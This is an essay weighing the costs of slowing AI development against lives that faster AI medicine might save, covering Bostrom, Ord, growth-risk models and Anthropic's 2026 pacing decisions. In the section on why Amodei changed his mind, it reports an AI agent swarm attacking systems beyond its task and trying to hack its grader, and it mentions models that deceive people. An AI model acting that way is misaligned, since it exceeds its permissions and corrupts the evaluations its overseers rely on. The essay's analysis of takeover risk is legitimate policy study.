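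In an example where the risk to humanity's survival is now about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long term. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small, but supporters of a slowdown would expect the chance to fall.

The result depends on safety measures keeping pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Extinction risk starts at 1% a year. If technology grows with the square root of time, protection outpaces it and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, extinction is eventually certain, although humanity would have an even chance of lasting almost 1,300 years. This counterexample is much closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry, because lawmaking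 and treaty negotiations do not automatically speed up with research.

The argument also concerns progress in general, so someone could accept all of it and still want to speed up vaccines while slowing research on engineered viruses.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay on the impersonal view. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, $10^{23}$ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose about 100 trillion possible lives. If the inhabitants were digital minds running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about $10^{29}$ lives a second.

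Bostrom nevertheless argued that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, delaying it by one year loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years. People now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom introduced the term for the loss from delay.

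On this view, even a medical breakthrough that saved everyone now alive would hardly affect the total. About 62 million people die each year, which is fewer than the possible lives lost in a millionth of a second of delay. This follows from counting all possible lives equally, though many people will take it as a reason to reject the method.

The argument also assumes, less obviously, that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets through the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in a paper that Harris (2023) describes in *Summary*. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century forever, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk to 10% raises that average to 4.5, a gain of 50 years rather than 100 million. The future has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer than this one.

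### Bringing the whole future forward

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different difficulty in 2024. If every advance came a year earlier, humanity would enjoy the benefits for an extra year only if its end did not also come earlier. People who want faster progress often take the extra year for granted.

Suppose a year of humanity's existence is worth 1 unit today and will eventually be worth 100. If all progress comes a year earlier but humanity still ends on the same date, perhaps because of a natural disaster, humanity loses one year at today's standard and gains one at the highest standard. The total rises by 99 units. But if humanity's own technology causes the end, the end might also come a year earlier. Humanity would then lose a year at today's standard and gain nothing, so the total would fall by 1 unit.

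On these numbers, speeding up still seems worthwhile even if there is only a 2% chance that the end date is fixed. But the possible gain of 99 units is tiny compared with the value of the whole future. If humanity could have a billion years worth 100 units each, raising extinction risk by just one in a billion would cancel that gain. So how faster progress affects extinction risk matters much more than when its benefits arrive.

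Ord's point applies when everything moves forward together. If cures come earlier but dangerous technologies don't, people get more healthy years before humanity ends. Ord therefore suggests thinking less about overall speed and more about which kinds of progress to advance relative to others.

### If AI outlived humanity

Some supporters of faster AI reject the comparison with billions of years. They argue that an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist and could build a civilisation and spread across the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life to settle other stars. An AI takeover would then be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the astronomical number of later lives would not be at stake. They conclude that the danger should be weighed against the number of living people whom faster medicine could save.

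With stakes of this size, the numbers of lives saved and lost by a delay are much closer. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would prevent about 83 million expected deaths among people now alive. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If AI could have saved more than 13% of them, a delay that reduced the risk by one point would lose more lives than it saved. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would save far more lives than it lost, and at least one defender of acceleration would accept it.

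But an AI civilisation might not be worth much. If the systems had no conscious experience, nobody would be there to enjoy it. Defenders of acceleration reply that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can be conscious. They may be right, but conscious AI could still suffer or spend its existence on goals that hardly anyone would consider worthwhile. Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, which Goff (2025) sets out, includes futures in which civilisation survives but develops in a badly flawed way.

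Bostrom's numbers are also so large that his argument survives even if AI would outlive us. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, and thinks it would otherwise be worth nothing. Only 1% of the original stakes would remain, but cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years.

The stronger part of the rejoinder is about prediction. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, so confident claims about the next billion years seem far-fetched. Someone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that the delay would permanently improve the course of that future rather than postpone the same outcome. Survival is the best candidate for such a lasting effect, because extinction can't be reversed, but they must still show that a particular delay would make survival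 more likely.

Defenders of acceleration doubt that it would. They argue that cars, aircraft and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This works when most failures are small. Growiec and Prettner answer that people would have no second attempt after a hostile AI had taken control. One critic noted that if society learns by using a technology, very rapid change gives it less time to learn. Another proposed speeding up specialised tools for biology while slowing down general AI. The reply was that better medical software isn't enough. A bigger research budget in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium production.

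### Does any method count the damage from going too fast?

These methods mostly measure different things. Jones counts consumption, years of life and extinction, while Growiec and Prettner count consumption and extinction. Bostrom (2003) counts possible lives, and Ord considers how good each year is and when humanity ends. In all of them, rapid change is harmless unless it alters the chance or date of humanity's end.

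One of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios comes close to including it. In that scenario, the yearly risk of extinction rises as people consume more, for instance because of pollution or loss of purpose. But the risk depends on how much people consume, not on how quickly consumption grew. A society that took 500 years to reach a given level of consumption would face the same yearly risk there as one that took 20.

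Trammell and Aschenbrenner do include speed directly. In one version of their model, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, $\zeta$ (zeta). If $\zeta$ is 1, doing ten risky experiments in one year is as dangerous as doing one a year for ten years. They place Jones's first model in this category. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk but halves the time, so the total risk doubles. Squeezing a century of technology into a decade would likewise multiply the total risk by ten.

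Good policy could offset much of this. In their model, faster progress can reduce total risk even when $\zeta$ is well above 1, because people respond to greater danger with more protection. But they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments. This is true of testing sewage for new viruses, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself.

If existing technology and rapid change are both dangerous, the safest speed may be somewhere in the middle. Suppose existing technology brings a risk of 0.1% a year, and change adds a risk of 0.01% a year at today's speed, which grows with the square of the speed. The table uses these invented numbers to show the approximate risk from a century's worth of technology at different speeds.

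| Speed compared with today | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from rapid change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 3.2 times | 3.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 times | 1% | 10% | 11% |

In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), that rate may still have an upper limit if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. Nobody has measured that limit for AI.

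Even this model counts only catastrophes that end civilisation or ruin it permanently. It leaves out harms such as a bankrupt pension system, a collapsed fishery or ten years of mass unemployment. One way to include them is to treat them as extra deaths, as in the earlier adjustment to Bostrom's model. If social upheaval added 0.25% to the yearly chance of dying in Jones's model, the acceptable extinction risk at $\gamma=2$ would fall from 29% to 17%, with the same cures and growth. Choosing a realistic figure would require evidence of how societies cope with a century of change in a decade, but post-war Ceylon had about 25 years to absorb a much smaller shock.

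## Anthropic's decision to slow down in 2026

Amodei had to choose a pace for Anthropic without reliable values for most of the numbers in these models. He had personal reasons to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that he began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In both essays, however, he asks AI companies to go more slowly.

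### Why he changed his mind

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could barely act on their own, let alone deceive anyone. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 models could act on their own and deceive people, so researchers could learn from studying them.

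Two developments persuaded Amodei that they also needed more time. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

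The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

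Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, while outside evaluators check that they have. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well.

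*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, but that President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said it would help China. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but questions whether the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international slowdown. The AI Daily Brief reported the complaint that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

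### What Anthropic slowed

The second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

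Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that block misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

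One LessWrong reader wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public false claim. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish their findings. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do the company much harm.

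### The laws he proposed

Amodei thinks voluntary steps can't be enough, because one careless company could endanger everyone. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to require of companies at the frontier:

- **Risk assessments:** a company completes one whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
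- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model, and the government can block its training or release.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders with roughly the access of employees check a company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company waits before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** the law limits how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

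The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. To control the pace of AI development, Amodei considered capping the computing power companies use for AI research, but he preferred to block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. He thought this would give companies a reason to make their models safer. A cap is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, which is still very hard.

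Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027 and had promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### Why not stop altogether?

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

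A commenter on LessWrong used hypothetical numbers to argue for staying in the race. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when a careless one does, the careful company would make things worse by dropping out. But this argument treats the two percentages as fixed, and the careful company's own speed may lower both by pushing its rivals to hurry.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still influence others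 without leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead and still pursue the strategy.

Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that good choices can make the risk "very small". This seems fair, because nobody has yet shown that careful managers can keep control of an AI far more capable than they are. Better filters may well prevent a known kind of misuse, but that is an easier problem. Mowshowitz does support much of the legal programme, including leaving states free to pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

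In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomes most of the proposals but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't lead China by that long, so it would need an international agreement. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious while governments negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China down.

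Amodei's own figures support part of this. He wants an extra year or two, but says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the American companies used their whole lead for safety, they would gain between a quarter and all of the time he wants. He hopes to lengthen the lead by blocking China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, and by making American models harder to steal or imitate. That might work, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate.

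### How little the delay delays

Lifland's group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the delay stops one training run while other research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models and use what they learn when the big run begins.

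The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland's model suggests that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the second milestone by about three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

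Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised Bostrom's paper, found these delays absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that loss by 84 days. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

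The six weeks may still be worth more than Lifland's estimate suggests, depending on what the staff get done in them. If Anthropic uses them to secure the next model's weights, the model will be harder to steal for as long as it exists. Moving more than 100 people to safety work could easily matter more than the change of date.

### What a delay could cost in lives

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives an upper limit on the number of deaths each delay might cause. The last column shows how much the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save the same number of people, on average, out of the 8.3 billion now alive.

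| Delay | Deaths from all causes in that time | Equivalent cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days (estimated effect of the pretraining delay) | 340,000 to 510,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points |
| 4 weeks (14-day wait, if kept up) | 4.8 million | 0.06 points |
| 6 weeks (the pretraining delay itself) | 7.1 million | 0.09 points |
| 3.5 to 5 months (60- to 90-day legal wait) | 18 to 26 million | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
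| 1 to 2 years (the time Amodei wants) | 62 to 124 million | 0.7 to 1.5 points |

Blaming Anthropic for 7.1 million deaths would mean assuming that a six-week delay to one training run will also delay cures by six weeks. If Lifland is right, the first row is a better guide.

Even the first row is too high, because more powerful AI wouldn't prevent every death. Some people die in accidents or wars, and many die of diseases that doctors can already treat, such as malaria. A cancer patient saved by AI might die of a stroke a few years later, so the loss from delay would often be a few years of life.

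Clinical trials make it harder to estimate how many deaths a delay causes. A new drug takes years to reach patients, so the next model could have saved hardly anyone who dies during this winter's delay. That alone doesn't reduce the number of deaths the delay causes, because they may come later. If discovery, testing and approval all move back by three days, the people who lose out are those who die in the last three days before the cure arrives, perhaps in the 2030s. But if drugs are already waiting for hospitals and volunteers, a drug that is ready for trials three days late may reach patients on almost the same date.

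A delay at one company also needn't delay medicine by the same amount, because biologists can keep using existing models and other companies can train new ones. This argument would be weaker if every frontier company slowed down together, as Amodei wants.

The longer delays need a serious defence. If AI could have prevented every death in the meantime, two extra years would have to cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points to be justified. Amodei estimates the risk at 10 to 25%, so reducing it by a tenth would be enough at the upper end but not at the lower. With more realistic hopes for medicine, a smaller cut would do. Lifland's "many years" might mean ten or more, and a ten-year delay would need a cut of about 7.5 points if AI could have prevented every death. That is a large reduction if the risk is 10%, but not if it is 50%.

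### Slowing general AI but not medicine

People could avoid much of the harm of a slowdown if they could slow the most dangerous AI without slowing medicine. In 2023, the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed an objection from someone on Twitter that people with terminal illnesses couldn't wait for a moratorium on AI. She thought it deserved a proper answer. If AI could do the work of medical researchers, there might soon be hundreds of millions of researchers instead of tens of thousands. Anyone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years.

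Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI development might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted it to go more slowly, because humanity couldn't recover from the worst outcomes. One reader replied that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying and reached the same conclusion.

Another reader thought the choice was partly a false one. The danger seemed to come from large language models, while much of the promising work in medicine used other kinds of AI, so caution about language models needn't delay that work. Someone replied that even a narrow AI would already threaten civilisation if it were as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language.

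The distinction between general and specialised AI has also become less clear since 2023. Retro improved its proteins with a specialised model, but Anthropic searched for new enzymes with Claude, a general one. By late 2026 the more practical version of the idea is to use existing models of both kinds for medicine while taking longer to build stronger general ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a little like this, because it restricts research on better AI but not medical research. The pause on releases is less selective, since biologists outside the company also have to wait for the new models.

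### David Wood's mice

David Wood, who runs the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, thinks progress against ageing would make AI safer. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argues that some people tolerate reckless AI development because they expect to die of old age without it. He thinks they would have less reason to take that risk if they saw that existing science could treat ageing.

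Wood wants to show this in mice. His foundation aims to take ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months, and at least double their remaining time, to an average lifespan of at least 42 months. The treatments repair several kinds of damage at once, for example by clearing out worn-out cells and partly reprogramming others. A first project, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments, whose benefits added up but fell short of the goal. A second project, now in its pilot phase, will try eight.

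He argues that researchers mainly lack data on how such treatments work together, and that smarter AI can't make up for this. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had been collecting since 1971. It shows what specialised AI can do and how long the data can take to gather.

Wood's timetable is uncertain, as he says, and he is raising money for the experiments. He hopes for success in mice by the end of 2030 and, by 2040, for routine treatments that make people at least ten years younger biologically. On the simplified life table used earlier, a 60-year-old with the death risks of a 50-year-old would gain about eight years of life. They would still age, but their chance of dying in any given year would be about 60% lower. With such treatments, far fewer old people would die while AI development slowed for safety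 research.

It is less clear that this would change how AI companies behave. Wood admits that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive the race, and he offers no evidence of how much fear of death contributes. One leader, Amodei, did enter AI for the sake of medicine, but the first reason he gives for not stopping is authoritarian states.

### What it would take

For the third course to work, existing AI would have to do a large part of what stronger AI could do for medicine. If stronger AI could prevent half of all deaths and existing AI could prevent a fifth, delaying stronger AI by a year would result in about 19 million more deaths (30% of 62 million). If existing AI could prevent two-fifths, the figure would be about 6 million. Nobody knows the real shares. The evidence from rentosertib suggests the difference between existing and stronger AI may be small for the next few years, because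 most of the remaining delay comes after a drug has been designed. The difference could be much larger for ageing, where biologists may still be missing the main ideas.

AI would also need other funding, because medicine alone could hardly support it on today's scale. Governments could make up some of the difference by paying for trials and shared data, which specialised AI needs anyway. They would have to control access to tools that could help design a virus, without shutting out people designing vaccines.

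The slowdown in general AI would have to hold as well. If one company or country kept going, its AI might reach dangerous levels before the specialised tools had cured anything, and everyone else would have given up their lead.
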